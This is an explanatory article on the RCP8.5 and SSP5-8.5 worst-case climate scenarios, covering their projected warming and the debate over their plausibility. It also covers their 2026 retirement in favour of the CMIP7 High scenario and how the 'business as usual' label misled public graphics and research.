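Sea level depends even less on the pathway, at least this century. Oceans and ice sheets respond so slowly that RCP8.5 adds only 23 cm to the average rise under RCP2.6. By 2100, the IPCC projected a rise of 0.52 to 0.98 m under RCP8.5, with the sea still rising by 8 to 16 mm a year. These figures probably understate the difference between pathways, because the IPCC treated sudden changes in the ice sheets as largely independent of the scenario, saying too little was known to do otherwise. It added that if the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet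 resting on the seabed collapsed, the sea could rise several tenths of a metre more this century.

Under RCP8.5, the IPCC also considered it likely that the Arctic Ocean would be nearly ice-free in September before mid-century. The Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, was projected to weaken by 34% on average, with a range of 12 to 54%. The IPCC thought it very unlikely to collapse this century under any of the pathways. The pH of the ocean surface was projected to fall by about 0.3, which would roughly double its acidity.

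### What the IPCC projected in 2021

The IPCC's next assessment replaced RCP8.5 with SSP5-8.5 and used a newer generation of models. Its best estimate for 2081–2100 was 4.4 °C above 1850–1900, with a "very likely" range (at least 90%) of 3.3 to 5.7 °C. Some of the new models projected faster warming than other evidence supported, so the IPCC set this range by combining the models' results with observed warming and a separate assessment of climate sensitivity.

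The IPCC's best estimate barely changed between the 2013 and 2021 reports, but its confidence grew. Adding 0.61 °C to both ends of the 2013 range gives 3.2 to 5.4 °C, almost the same as the 2021 range for SSP5-8.5. (The IPCC did not make this conversion itself, because it lacked a good method for combining the uncertainties.) The IPCC gave the 2013 range a probability of at least 66% and the 2021 range at least 90%. Very high warming by 2100 was still possible under this scenario, but the IPCC could now put tighter limits on its probability.

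### The extension to 2300

Meinshausen and colleagues extended RCP8.5 beyond 2100 by keeping emissions constant until 2150 and then reducing them linearly until concentrations stopped rising in 2250. Carbon dioxide rises from 936 ppm in 2100 to 1,429 ppm in 2150 and levels off at 1,962 ppm, about seven times the pre-industrial concentration.

This was a compromise between two other options. Holding concentrations at their 2100 level would have required emissions to drop abruptly. Keeping emissions constant until 2300 would have raised carbon dioxide to around 3,000 ppm, and it was unclear whether there was enough fossil fuel for that.

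The extension's final forcing of 12 W/m2 equals about 3.1 doublings of carbon dioxide, which would eventually warm the world by about 9.2 °C if the sensitivity is 3 °C. The IPCC's full 2013 report projected 7.8 °C above 1986–2005 for the last two decades of the 23rd century, with a range of 3.0 to 12.6 °C. The scenario's central projection therefore reaches 8 °C or more only in the 23rd century, after another 150 years of very high emissions. The extension of SSP5-8.5 is similar, with 2,162 ppm of carbon dioxide and a forcing of 12.7 W/m2 in 2300.

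Few models had projected sea level as far ahead as 2300. For scenarios as high as RCP8.5, the IPCC projected a rise of 1 m to more than 3 m by then, compared with less than 1 m for RCP2.6. It also estimated that the Greenland ice sheet would almost disappear if warming stayed above a threshold somewhere between 1 and 4 °C, which would raise sea level by up to 7 m over a thousand years or more.

### Why people quote different figures

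All of the central estimates below describe the warming under RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5, and none of them is wrong:

| Warming | Scenario | Period | Compared with | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 °C | SSP5-8.5 | 2081–2100 | 1995–2014 | IPCC assessment, 2021 |
| 3.7 °C | RCP8.5 | 2081–2100 | 1986–2005 | average of full climate models, 2013 |
| 4.3 °C | RCP8.5 | 2081–2100 | 1850–1900 | the same, plus 0.61 °C |
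| 4.4 °C | SSP5-8.5 | 2081–2100 | 1850–1900 | IPCC assessment, 2021 |
| 4.5 °C | RCP8.5 | 2100 | pre-industrial | one simple model, 2011 |
| 4.9 °C | RCP8.5 | 2100 | 1850–1900 | another simple model, 2026 |

The reference period makes the biggest difference. A later one leaves out warming that had already happened, so it gives a smaller number for the same future. The IPCC's *High-warming storylines for changes in annual mean temperature*, a set of maps in the 2021 report, measures from 1995–2014. This lowers the best estimate from 4.4 °C to 3.5 °C and the upper end from 5.7 °C to 4.8 °C. The top of the 2013 range for RCP8.5 is also 4.8 °C, but this is a coincidence, because that figure is measured from 1986–2005 and has a different probability.

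The average for 2081–2100 is also lower than the figure for 2100, because the temperature is still rising quickly. In a simple model run by Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, warming under SSP5-8.5 averages 4.2 °C over 2081–2100 and reaches between 4.6 and 4.7 °C in 2100.

Models project different amounts of warming even when the period and baseline match, as the two simple models in the table show. The projections also depend on whether modellers start from concentrations or emissions. When researchers gave climate models the emissions behind RCP8.5 instead of its fixed concentrations, carbon dioxide ended up 44 ppm higher on average, and the forcing was about 0.25 W/m2 higher (Hausfather 2019, *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*). By the calculation at the start of this section, that adds roughly 0.1 °C by 2100, although individual models differed more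 than the average suggests.

Finally, a figure may be a central estimate or one end of a range. Science Feedback's *What is RCP8.5* puts the warming at "as much as 5C", which is close to Hausfather's median for 2100, although the wording suggests an upper limit. The top of Hausfather's range is 6.5 °C.

Some sources mix up RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5. The Week's *The worst-case climate scenario just got better* (2026) gives RCP8.5 a carbon dioxide concentration of 1,135 ppm in 2100, but that is the value for SSP5-8.5. The mistake is hard to spot because the warming in the same sentence, around 4.5 °C, is reasonable for either scenario.

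These differences can distort comparisons between older and newer projections. The highest of the scenarios that replaced the SSP set in 2026 reaches 3.3 °C in 2100. Measured in the same way and with the same model, that scenario warms 1.6 °C less than RCP8.5. The 3.7 °C that the IPCC reported for RCP8.5 in 2013 is not directly comparable with the 3.3 °C, because it is an average for 2081–2100 and leaves out the warming before 1986–2005. Subtracting one from the other would give a drop of only 0.4 °C.

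### Four generations of highest scenarios

For that comparison, Hausfather ran the highest scenario of each generation since 2000 through one simple climate model, FaIR. He used 841 versions of the model with different settings, which together match the IPCC's 2021 assessment of climate sensitivity as well as past warming and ocean heat. Because he used the same model for every scenario, differences in the results come only from the scenarios.

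| Highest scenario | Used in IPCC reports of | Warming in 2100 above 1850–1900 (5–95% range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SRES A1FI | 2001 and 2007 | 4.6 °C (3.5–6.1) |
| RCP8.5 | 2013–14 | 4.9 °C (3.7–6.5) |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2021 | 4.6 °C (3.5–6.2) |
| CMIP7 "High" | the next assessment | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |

The top of the range hardly moved for two decades, even though different teams built the scenarios on very different assumptions. This is partly because each set of scenarios was meant to include a very high case.

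Hausfather finds the most warming under RCP8.5, although its carbon dioxide emissions are lower than those of SSP5-8.5, and attributes this to its much higher methane and nitrous oxide. The IPCC's 2021 tables instead give RCP8.5 the lower forcing in 2090, at 8.5 W/m2 compared with 9.2 for SSP5-8.5. This may be because Hausfather started from emissions, while the IPCC's tables used concentrations fixed in advance. The 0.3 °C difference in warming between the two scenarios is small compared with the ranges, so it is safest to treat them as about equally warm.

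The runs have two other weaknesses, neither of which is large enough to explain the fall to 3.3 °C. The data for A1FI and RCP8.5 lacked some minor gases and pollutants, which Hausfather filled in from other scenarios. For the highest scenarios, FaIR gives 0.1 to 0.3 °C less warming than the IPCC's own assessment.

The High scenario projects less warming than SSP5-8.5 because its emissions are lower. They total about 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, about half of the roughly 7,600 billion in SSP5-8.5. In 2100 they are still 55 billion tonnes a year, compared with 126 billion in SSP5-8.5. Total warming falls by less than half because about 1.4 °C has already happened. The warming still to come drops from about 3.2 to 1.9 °C.

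The warming ranges for the old and new scenarios overlap. The High scenario leads to 4.4 °C by 2100 if the climate is unusually sensitive, which is more than the 3.5 °C under SSP5-8.5 if the climate is unusually insensitive. Lower emissions make warming of more than 4 °C this century much less likely, but they don't rule it out.

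## Whether RCP8.5 was a plausible future, and why it was retired

RCP8.5 reaches such high temperatures largely because its coal use in 2100 is several times today's level. Researchers have argued for about a decade over whether coal use could grow that much. In April 2026, the group that designs scenarios for CMIP judged RCP8.5's level of emissions implausible and chose a lower scenario for the top of its range. Few researchers now defend RCP8.5 as a likely outcome for 2100, but they disagree about whether the world was ever heading for it.

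### The society behind RCP8.5

Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), the IIASA team that built the scenario, gave figures for the crowded, slowly developing world described earlier in *RCP 8.5*. By 2100 its 12 billion people produce about $250 trillion a year in 2005 dollars, or roughly $20,000 each, which was well below the median of the scenarios published at the time. Countries trade little energy or technology and rely on domestic fuels.

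Technical progress is also slow in RCP8.5. Energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of output, falls by 0.5% a year, compared with about 1% a year between 1940 and 2000. Over the 95 years from 2005 to 2100, the slower rate reduces energy use per dollar by 38%. The historical rate would reduce it by 62%, so the same economy would need almost 40% less energy in 2100 than in RCP8.5.

Clean energy also stays expensive in RCP8.5. The scenario's learning rate for renewables, the fall in cost each time installed capacity doubles, is below 10%. A hundredfold expansion (between six and seven doublings) would halve the cost at a learning rate of 10%, and cut it by more than three-quarters at 20%.

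Under these assumptions, energy demand almost triples and fossil fuels meet most of it. Oil and gas prices roughly double by mid-century as the easily extracted deposits run short, so producers start turning coal into liquid fuel. Riahi and colleagues report that coal use grows almost tenfold by 2100, while later authors usually say fivefold. Much of the difference probably comes from using different starting years, since the world burned far more coal in the 2010s than in 2000. After 2050, nuclear power and biomass also generate a large share of the electricity.

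Each of these assumptions is defensible alone, but RCP8.5 requires all of them to hold at once for most of a century. This is why its emissions were so high compared with other baseline scenarios of the time.

RCP8.5 looked less extreme in 2011 than it does now. Hausfather, Peters and Forster recall in *On the death of RCP8.5* that global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and that electric vehicles hardly existed. That growth is equivalent to about 2.7% a year. RCP8.5 triples carbon dioxide emissions by 2100, which requires growth of only about 1.2% a year, but sustained for some ninety years.

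### Whether there is enough coal

*The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, 2016) argued that energy modellers had greatly overestimated how much coal people could mine. The argument depends on the difference between resources, all the coal thought to exist in the ground, and reserves, the much smaller part that companies could mine profitably with current technology. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi published a journal critique based on this working paper in 2017.

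Modellers had often treated coal as a nearly unlimited backup for when oil and gas ran short. In older assessments, coal reserves were large enough to last more than 300 years at the then-current rate of production. Modellers assumed that the ratio of reserves to production would stay high, because rising prices would encourage companies to look for more coal and make poorer deposits worth mining, as often happens with oil and gas.

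Reported reserves of hard coal, which holds most of the energy in coal reserves, fell by about 15% after 2000, even though coal prices and production both doubled. The energy in those reserves had fallen by two-thirds since the assessments of around 1990, and the ratio of reserves to production was below 100 years. Geologists already knew where most of the coal was, so they mainly learned from further study how much of it was too deep, too thin or too fractured to mine. Countries also corrected inconsistent definitions and double-counting. Larger mining machines raised productivity but could not work every kind of deposit.

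Assessments in the late 1980s implied that burning all coal reserves would release more than 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi put the modern figure at less than 400 billion (about 1,470 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide). This is only a fifth to just over a quarter of the emissions needed in climate models to match RCP8.5's concentrations. Burning far more coal than the reserves contain would probably require a technology such as underground gasification, which converts coal to gas without mining it. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi thought its commercial use unlikely. A large market for liquid fuel made from coal would also have to develop, in competition with renewables and unconventional oil.

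The weakness of this argument is that better technology or higher prices can turn resources into reserves, and total coal resources are far larger than anything RCP8.5 would use. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi accept that nobody can know how much coal is recoverable without foreseeing discoveries, technology, prices and regulation. Their evidence shows that modellers had poor grounds for assuming cheap and plentiful coal, which is enough to make RCP8.5 a bad default, but it doesn't prove that burning as much coal as RCP8.5 requires is physically impossible.

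### Cheaper clean energy and the plateau in coal use

Even if coal is plentiful, people might choose not to burn it. In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had stopped growing.

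This objection is harder to answer than the one about reserves because it doesn't depend on geology. RCP8.5 is based on the assumption that fossil fuels keep a cost advantage until 2100. If solar and wind power are cheaper, a country has less reason to expand coal, even if its government has no interest in the climate. A government could still subsidise coal or block wind farms, but reproducing RCP8.5 would require many governments to do so for decades, at growing expense.

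The climate scientist Michael Mann objected on the day the comment appeared. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, noted that a newspaper opinion piece dismissing the need for rapid emission cuts had relied heavily on an earlier article by Hausfather that made a similar argument. His worry about how people use the finding is reasonable, but it is not evidence about whether coal use will quintuple. Hausfather and Peters had anticipated this worry and wrote that lower expectations did not make climate action less urgent.

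### Whether emissions were following RCP8.5

The most direct defence came later in 2020, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* by Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy. They found that the scenario's total CO2 emissions were within 1% of the historical record, that it best matched emissions expected up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and that its emissions in 2100 were "highly plausible". They recommended it for assessing physical risks, especially in the near and medium term.

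Cumulative emissions are a sensible thing to compare, because warming depends mainly on the total, but 15 years of them are a poor guide to 2100. If two scenarios both start at 30 billion tonnes a year in 2005, and emissions grow by 2% a year in one and 1% in the other, their totals differ by only 7% after 15 years. By 2100, annual emissions are about 197 billion tonnes in the first and 77 billion in the second. A cumulative total also changes slowly, so it can stay close to a scenario's total for years after annual emissions have begun to drop below those in the scenario.

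More recent data favour the critics. According to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*, emissions in recent years have largely followed the middle-of-the-road scenario.

The argument from past emissions is much stronger for 2050 than for 2100. *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, the announcement from the authors' own institute, Woodwell Climate Research Center, emphasised the earlier date. An engineer planning a drainage system to last until 2050 loses little by using RCP8.5, because the pathways are still fairly close together then. A researcher estimating whether harvests will fail in 2090 can't rely on the same argument.

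### Estimates of the probability

*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024) quantifies how plausible high radiative forcing is, which none of these arguments does. The study used 10,000 projections of emissions, built from experts' estimates of how population, economic growth and emissions intensity might change in each country. Each projection was run through 1,001 versions of FaIR, the simple climate model that Hausfather used.

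The table gives the resulting chances of exceeding the two highest scenarios of the previous generation in 2100.

| Scenario | Chance of higher annual CO2 emissions | Chance of higher radiative forcing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSP5-8.5 | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| SSP3-7.0 | 1.2% | 7.2% |

The world is much more likely to exceed RCP8.5's forcing than its emissions, because weaker carbon sinks or extra methane could push forcing that high even with lower emissions. Climate modellers have mainly used the scenario's concentrations, for which the relevant probability is 0.5%.

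These percentages depend on expert estimates, which are least reliable for rare events. The 0.03% figure represents only three of the 10,000 projections. Even with a large error, the chance of reaching 8.5 W/m2 by 2100 would be far below the 10% that people sometimes inferred from RCP8.5's rank among baseline scenarios.

Whether 0.5% is small enough to ignore depends on the purpose. Sarofim and colleagues chose 1% as the threshold for general climate analysis and acknowledged that others might choose differently. They mention that few people carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is below 10%, while one proposed limit for a large release of radiation from a nuclear plant was one in a million per year. For an outcome that might kill a large share of humanity, one in 200 is a high probability. But 0.5% is only the chance of reaching that forcing. The chance of a catastrophe would be 0.5%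 multiplied by the chance that such forcing leads to one, plus the risk at lower levels of forcing.

### The decision of April 2026

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven new scenarios for the next generation of climate models. It states that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends, citing Hausfather and Peters. The work began at a meeting in Reading in June 2023 and went through several rounds of review, some of them public.

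The retirement means that modelling groups will not run SSP5-8.5 as part of the new set. Nobody has withdrawn the old simulations, and researchers can keep using them. The IPCC did not make the decision, and Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) rejects President Trump's statement that the IPCC had "just admitted" the scenario was wrong.

Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". They set no numerical threshold and call plausibility a subjective judgement. They also decline to give the new scenarios probabilities, because such estimates depend on choices that researchers don't widely share. Their view that RCP8.5 is implausible is therefore the considered opinion of a large group of specialists and does not rest on a calculated probability. It is consistent with the 0.03% probability that Sarofim and colleagues found for emissions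 above those of SSP5-8.5.

Their judgement also depends on the unusual assumption that climate change would do no damage to economies, farming or ecosystems. The teams that produced the emissions scenarios left out this damage deliberately, because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate it and would count it twice if it were already included. Integrated assessment models also represent too few kinds of damage to give a complete account. Van Vuuren and colleagues note that the assumption matters most for the high scenarios, where the damage would be greatest.

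RCP8.5 excludes the damage that warming would do to the economy. Emissions can stay very high until 2100 only if the economy still has working mines, power stations and customers. If warming badly damaged that economy in the 2070s, emissions would probably fall below the level in the scenario. Damage might also raise emissions, for instance if poorer and more hostile countries abandoned climate policy, so it's unclear how much the exclusion distorts the result. Whichever effect is larger, a scenario that excludes damage can't be evidence that civilisation would survive the warming it describes.

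### Real progress, or an error from the start

Supporters of climate policy have treated the retirement as a success. The headline of *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (King, 2026), an article by a co-author of the 2026 paper, credits action that "is making a difference". Critics reply that nobody can take credit for avoiding something that was never going to happen.

Hausfather and colleagues think both sides are partly right, and tried to separate the two effects. They put the gap in warming by 2100 between RCP8.5 and the new Medium scenario, in which the policies of 2025 continue unchanged, at about 1.7 °C. Medium warms by 2.8 °C in their calculation. They then asked where the world would have been heading without recent progress, and took the average of the no-policy scenarios in the IPCC's database, which is about 3.5 °C:

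3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7 °C

By this estimate, policy and technology have lowered expected warming by 0.7 °C. The other 1.0 °C of the gap with RCP8.5 exists because that scenario was near the top of the range to begin with.

Nobody can observe a world without climate policy, and neither an average nor a percentile of published scenarios is a forecast. Hausfather and colleagues say a precise answer is impossible, and they think their estimate of 0.7 °C may be slightly too low because the scenarios in the database already include some of the fall in clean-energy costs since 2011. Two outside estimates from before the Paris Agreement support their starting point. The International Energy Agency expected 3.5 °C of warming, and the research group Climate Action Tracker expected 3.6 °C. Climate Action Tracker's projection for current policies has since fallen by 1 °C, to 2.6 °C. But the final version of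 Medium produces slightly more warming than the draft, 2.9 °C in Hausfather's later runs, which would reduce their estimate to 0.6 °C. An estimate between 0.5 and 1 °C seems fair.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to climate policy, because policy and technology developed together. American government laboratories helped develop solar panels in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies created a larger market for them, and Chinese investment then drove the price down. Some of those governments wanted energy security or exports as much as they wanted to limit warming.

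The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argues that the scenario was wrong from the beginning. Pielke (2026), in *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*, compares research based on it to an excellent weather forecast for Mars, which is no help to someone planning a picnic on Earth. Pielke thinks its main flaw was assuming a return to coal. *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (Pielke 2026) traces this criticism to the energy researcher Jesse Ausubel, who complained in 1995 that the IPCC's first "business as usual" scenario reversed a long decline in the carbon released per unit of energy. If Ausubel could see the problem in 1995, the later fall in solar prices can't be the only reason such scenarios look implausible today.

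Hausfather and colleagues concede much of this, writing that a tripling of emissions may never have been very plausible, even in 2011, though a doubling was quite possible. But the mistake was less obvious then than Pielke suggests. Skeptical Science's *Moving away from high-end emissions scenarios* notes that around 2010 many researchers expected about 4 °C of warming by 2100 under the policies of the time. It also cites a 2008 paper in which Pielke and his co-authors made the opposite criticism of baseline scenarios, that modellers were too optimistic in assuming economies would reduce their carbon emissions on their own.

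RCP8.5 was a reasonable stress test. The error was to treat it as the expected future, a misreading that spread with the label "business as usual". Climate policy has lowered the expected outcome, but it explains only part of the gap between that outcome and RCP8.5.

### Doubts about the new High scenario

The new top scenario, High, has emissions "as high as plausible". Van Vuuren and colleagues imagine a world in which nationalism revives, countries put up trade barriers and governments repeal their climate policies. Local opposition stops wind farms, and material shortages stop solar panels and batteries from getting cheaper. Fossil fuel use still exceeds today's reserves by a wide margin, but stays well below estimated resources. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect High to be less likely than scenarios in the middle of the range, and do not present it as business as usual.

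High is lower than its predecessors because abandoning climate policy would no longer bring back the coal boom of RCP8.5. Hausfather gives cheap solar, wind and batteries as the reason, along with the plateau in coal use and more than $2 trillion a year of investment in clean energy. Modellers lowered it again while they were finishing it. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, reports that its fossil fuel emissions up to 2100 fell from 4,349 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the April draft to 3,438 billion in the final version, a cut of 21%. (The total of 3,820 billion given earlier also includes emissions from land use.)

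When the full data came out in September 2026, Pielke examined whether the High scenario was plausible. In High, coal use grows to 1.5 times its 2025 level by 2100 and keeps about the same share of the energy supply as today. Pielke considered this level of coal use extreme and unlikely, but plausible.

The carbon intensity of energy, meaning the carbon released per unit of energy, fell from 0.795 tonnes of carbon per kilowatt-year in 1900 to 0.516 in 2024. Pielke calculates a long-run decline of 0.40% a year, which would bring the figure to 0.370 by 2100. The High scenario follows that trend until 2050, then departs from it and ends at 0.471. Pielke calls this implausible on its face but asks to hear the justification.

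The objection is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the period used for the trend. By Pielke's figures, carbon intensity was 0.554 in 1990, so it has fallen by only about 0.2% a year since. If that slower decline continued, carbon intensity would reach about 0.44 in 2100, and High would be 7% above the trend instead of 27%. One would also expect a long pause in decarbonisation if governments gave up on climate policy and clean technology stopped improving. Still, it is fair to ask why the change after 2050 is so abrupt, and Pielke is right that the scenario's designers have published no formal analysis of its plausibility.

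In *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, Pielke (2026) also applies a stricter test of plausibility than the designers do, counting a scenario as plausible if it is consistent with recent emissions and near-term projections. Pielke finds no plausible scenario with median warming above 3 °C, which rules out High, at 3.3 °C. But this test tends to exclude any future in which governments sharply change course, and High is meant to explore such a change. Pielke's test is more useful for estimating what will probably happen, but it leaves out cases that matter for assessing risk.

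Many climate scientists consider the dispute irrelevant. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, calls the retirement a normal update and says that a climate model responds to emissions, whatever society produced them. High scenarios also have practical uses. In the last IPCC assessment, SSP5-8.5 was the only scenario in which enough models reached 3 and 4 °C of warming to show what such worlds would be like. Dessler (2026), in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, says the US government would be making a serious mistake if it removed references to the highest scenarios from its National Climate Assessment, as it has proposed. Pielke, replying to a comment below Schmidt's article, agreed that extreme scenarios have legitimate exploratory uses.

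One climate scientist whom Pielke quotes would drop the social storylines and give modellers only a range of concentrations. Pielke answers that economists, planners and regulators also use the scenarios and need information on population, income and institutions. Pielke's argument is stronger, at least for research on collapse. The High scenario is built on SSP3, a divided world, whereas SSP5-8.5 assumed a rich one. The designers found that both storylines could produce similar emissions, and chose SSP3 because its world is poorly placed to adapt. High has much less warming than SSP5-8.5 but a more vulnerable population, so the damage may not fall in proportion to the warming.

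## How scenario labels have been misread in public graphics

Most people know RCP8.5 from charts, maps and news articles, where a short label replaces detailed assumptions about a century of coal use, population change and policy. Many of these labels misleadingly presented an extreme scenario as the expected future, or as the only alternative to climate policy. Politicians have since used these mistakes to argue that the science was wrong.

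### The number read as degrees

The 8.5 in RCP8.5 is a radiative forcing in watts per square metre, but the name omits the unit, and Carbon Brief notes that some people mistake the number for a temperature. Reading it as 8.5 °C roughly doubles the IPCC's central projection for 2081–2100, which was 4.3 °C. The same mistake makes RCP4.5 seem about as hot as RCP8.5 is actually projected to be, and makes RCP2.6, which leads to about 1.6 °C, seem to exceed the Paris Agreement's 2 °C limit.

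Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fish will migrate as temperatures warm, putting fisheries at risk* comes close to this mistake. It maps summer fish habitat under RCP8.5 and tells readers to think of radiative forcing as "the amount of global warming". This is a tolerable simplification, but a reader who applies it to the maps' label will think RCP8.5 means 8.5 degrees of warming.

A Royal Geographical Society fact sheet avoids the problem by printing a temperature beside each pathway, such as more than 4 °C for RCP8.5. These figures still need careful reading, because the one for RCP6 is a ceiling, not a central projection. The sheet lists RCP6 as having a better than even chance of staying below 4 °C, while the central projection was 2.8 °C.

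### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The phrase "business as usual" is older than the RCPs. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) traces its use in climate assessments to the IPCC's first report in 1990, whose business-as-usual scenario projected radiative forcing of 10 W/m2 and warming of 2.9 to 6.2 °C by 2100. The IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES) abandoned the idea in 2000, calling a single scenario of this kind "neither desirable nor possible". Some environmental groups disliked the new approach because it suggested that emissions might fall a little without any climate policy.

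Riahi and colleagues brought back the phrase "business as usual" in their 2011 paper on RCP8.5. They called the scenario "a relatively conservative business as usual case" when comparing it with others, and "a high-emission business as usual scenario" in their conclusions. They meant that it was one of many possible futures without climate policy, and one with unusually high emissions. "Relatively conservative" referred to slow progress in energy efficiency, which pushes emissions up, but it sounds like "moderate". Riahi later told Hausfather, "I wished I would have been clearer".

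The wording might have done little damage if researchers had had another no-policy pathway. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four that came from a model run without climate policy, so it became the default, although RCP6 was closer to a typical no-policy future. Glen Peters, a co-author of the 2020 comment in *Nature*, told Hausfather that very few climate or energy modellers understood why the pathways had been developed.

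Pielke and Ritchie also blame the IPCC, which they say labelled RCP8.5 as the single business-as-usual scenario. This overstates the position of the panel's 2014 synthesis report, which placed scenarios without additional climate policy between RCP6 and RCP8.5.

The label soon spread beyond academic papers. *Risky Business*, a 2014 report on climate change and the American economy, described RCP8.5 as "the closest to a business-as-usual trajectory", as Heins recounts in *Climate Cooking*. Its backers included Michael Bloomberg and the former Treasury secretary Henry Paulson, who gave $500,000 each.

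The label also appeared on maps. *Projected change in global fisheries revenues under climate change* (2016) mapped the expected change in potential catch in 280 national fishing zones in the 2050s, using RCP8.5 as "the business-as-usual scenario". The projected global catch fell by 7.7% under RCP8.5 and by 4.1% under RCP2.6. The label does less harm here than it would on a map of 2100, because the pathways are still fairly close together in the 2050s. But readers who look up their own country on the map see only the result for the highest pathway.

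The US government's Fourth National Climate Assessment, from 2018, used RCP8.5 as its reference case. By Pielke's count, RCP8.5 accounted for more than half of the assessment's mentions of RCPs. The assessment also said that emissions were tracking RCP8.5. Peters objected that every scenario looks on track in its early years, because modellers start them all from the same base year.

Critics had noticed the problem well before then. Kummer, a blogger writing around the time of the 2015 Paris climate conference, called RCP8.5 a useful worst case but said it could not be business as usual because it required several long-standing trends to reverse.

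Chris Field, who had co-chaired part of the IPCC's 2014 assessment, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, defended the label. They wrote that it was still "100% accurate" to describe RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway with no climate policies. Pielke quotes their reply in an essay that Heins reposts in *How Groupthink, Misinformation, And Lack Of Self-Correction Undermined Climate Science*.

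Field and McNutt are right if "business as usual" means any future without climate policy. But many readers take it to mean the most likely future or the continuation of current policies, which is how PCIC's *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021) uses it. RCP8.5 was never shown to be either. In 2019 Hausfather and Ritchie applied the same phrase to a world that warms by 3 °C, according to an essay reposted on Skeptical Science. The phrase is best avoided because it can refer to warming of 3 °C or of more than 4 °C.

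In a chapter of the IPCC's 2022 report, Riahi and colleagues wrote that high-end scenarios such as RCP8.5 "are not typical" business-as-usual projections and that nobody should present them as such. But The Week still called RCP8.5 the "business-as-usual" model in its 2026 article about the scenario's retirement.

### How many studies used the label

Hausfather wrote in 2019 that hundreds of studies had called RCP8.5 business as usual. UnHerd put the number at dozens a year and cited a paper whose title begins "Business-as-usual will lead to super and ultra-extreme heatwaves". Nobody seems to have published an exact count.

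Much larger numbers also circulate, such as the 105,000 papers in Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, but they measure something else:

| What was counted | Period | Number of papers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call RCP8.5 "business as usual" | after the IPCC's 2013–14 reports, up to 2019 | "hundreds" | Hausfather |
| Use RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 | January 2020 to mid-June 2021 | more than 8,500 | Pielke and Ritchie |
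| Use RCP8.5 | January 2025 to May 2026 | about 7,500 | Pielke |
| Mention RCP8.5 | all years up to 2026 | 105,000 | Liebreich |

The last three rows include papers that used RCP8.5 properly, as a stress test or to separate the effect of greenhouse gases from natural variation. A search for mentions also finds papers that criticise the scenario. Liebreich thinks perhaps most of the 105,000 use it inappropriately, but this is a guess. Testing it would require reading a random sample and recording how each paper describes the scenario.

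Advice to researchers has at least become clearer. *Climate change scenarios in fisheries and aquatic conservation research*, a review of a field that has used RCP8.5 heavily, describes the highest scenarios as implausible and recommends that anyone using them give a clear reason and add caveats.

### Two curves captioned as action and inaction

A common climate graphic shows RCP8.5 and a lower pathway as two curves that start together and then separate. The caption labels RCP8.5 as what happens if governments do nothing and the lower pathway as what happens if they act.

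CIRC's *Human Choice, Warming, & Emissions*, from a climate service for the American Pacific Northwest, describes the RCPs as a range of choices "from cutting emissions right away to staying on our high emissions path", and says CIRC tends to use just two of them. The 2018 National Climate Assessment likewise treated RCP4.5 as the result of successful policy. *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty*, a study of North Sea cod, treats RCP8.5 as business as usual and RCP4.5 as "middle-of-the-road" mitigation. *Modelling ocean acidification effects with life stage-specific responses alters spatiotemporal patterns*, a study of American lobster, correctly explains that the RCP numbers refer to radiative forcing, but then describes RCP8.5 as "our current trajectory".

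The researchers who developed the RCPs had warned against this comparison, because the pathways came from different models with different populations and economies. Riahi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping RCP8.5's population and economic growth and adding limits on emissions until the forcing fell to the level of each lower pathway. Reaching 2.6 W/m2 meant avoiding 87% of the roughly 7,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in RCP8.5 over the century. This isolates the effect of policy, but only in a world that would otherwise have followed RCP8.5.

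The old comparison of SSP5-8.5 with SSP1-2.6 exaggerates how much warming stronger policy would avoid. In Hausfather's runs, warming in 2100 was 4.7 °C under SSP5-8.5 and 1.8 °C under SSP1-2.6, a difference of 2.9 °C. But if the policies of 2025 continue unchanged, warming reaches 2.9 °C, so strengthening them enough to limit it to 1.8 °C would avoid 1.1 °C. The old comparison makes the benefit look more than two and a half times as large. Avoiding 1.1 °C can still be well worthwhile, and that figure excludes whatever existing policies have already achieved.

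### What a shaded range covers

Hausfather reproduces a chart from the 2011 overview of the RCPs in which grey bands behind the four emissions curves mark the 90th and 98th percentiles of published scenarios. The bands cover only scenarios that modellers had published, so actual emissions could fall outside them.

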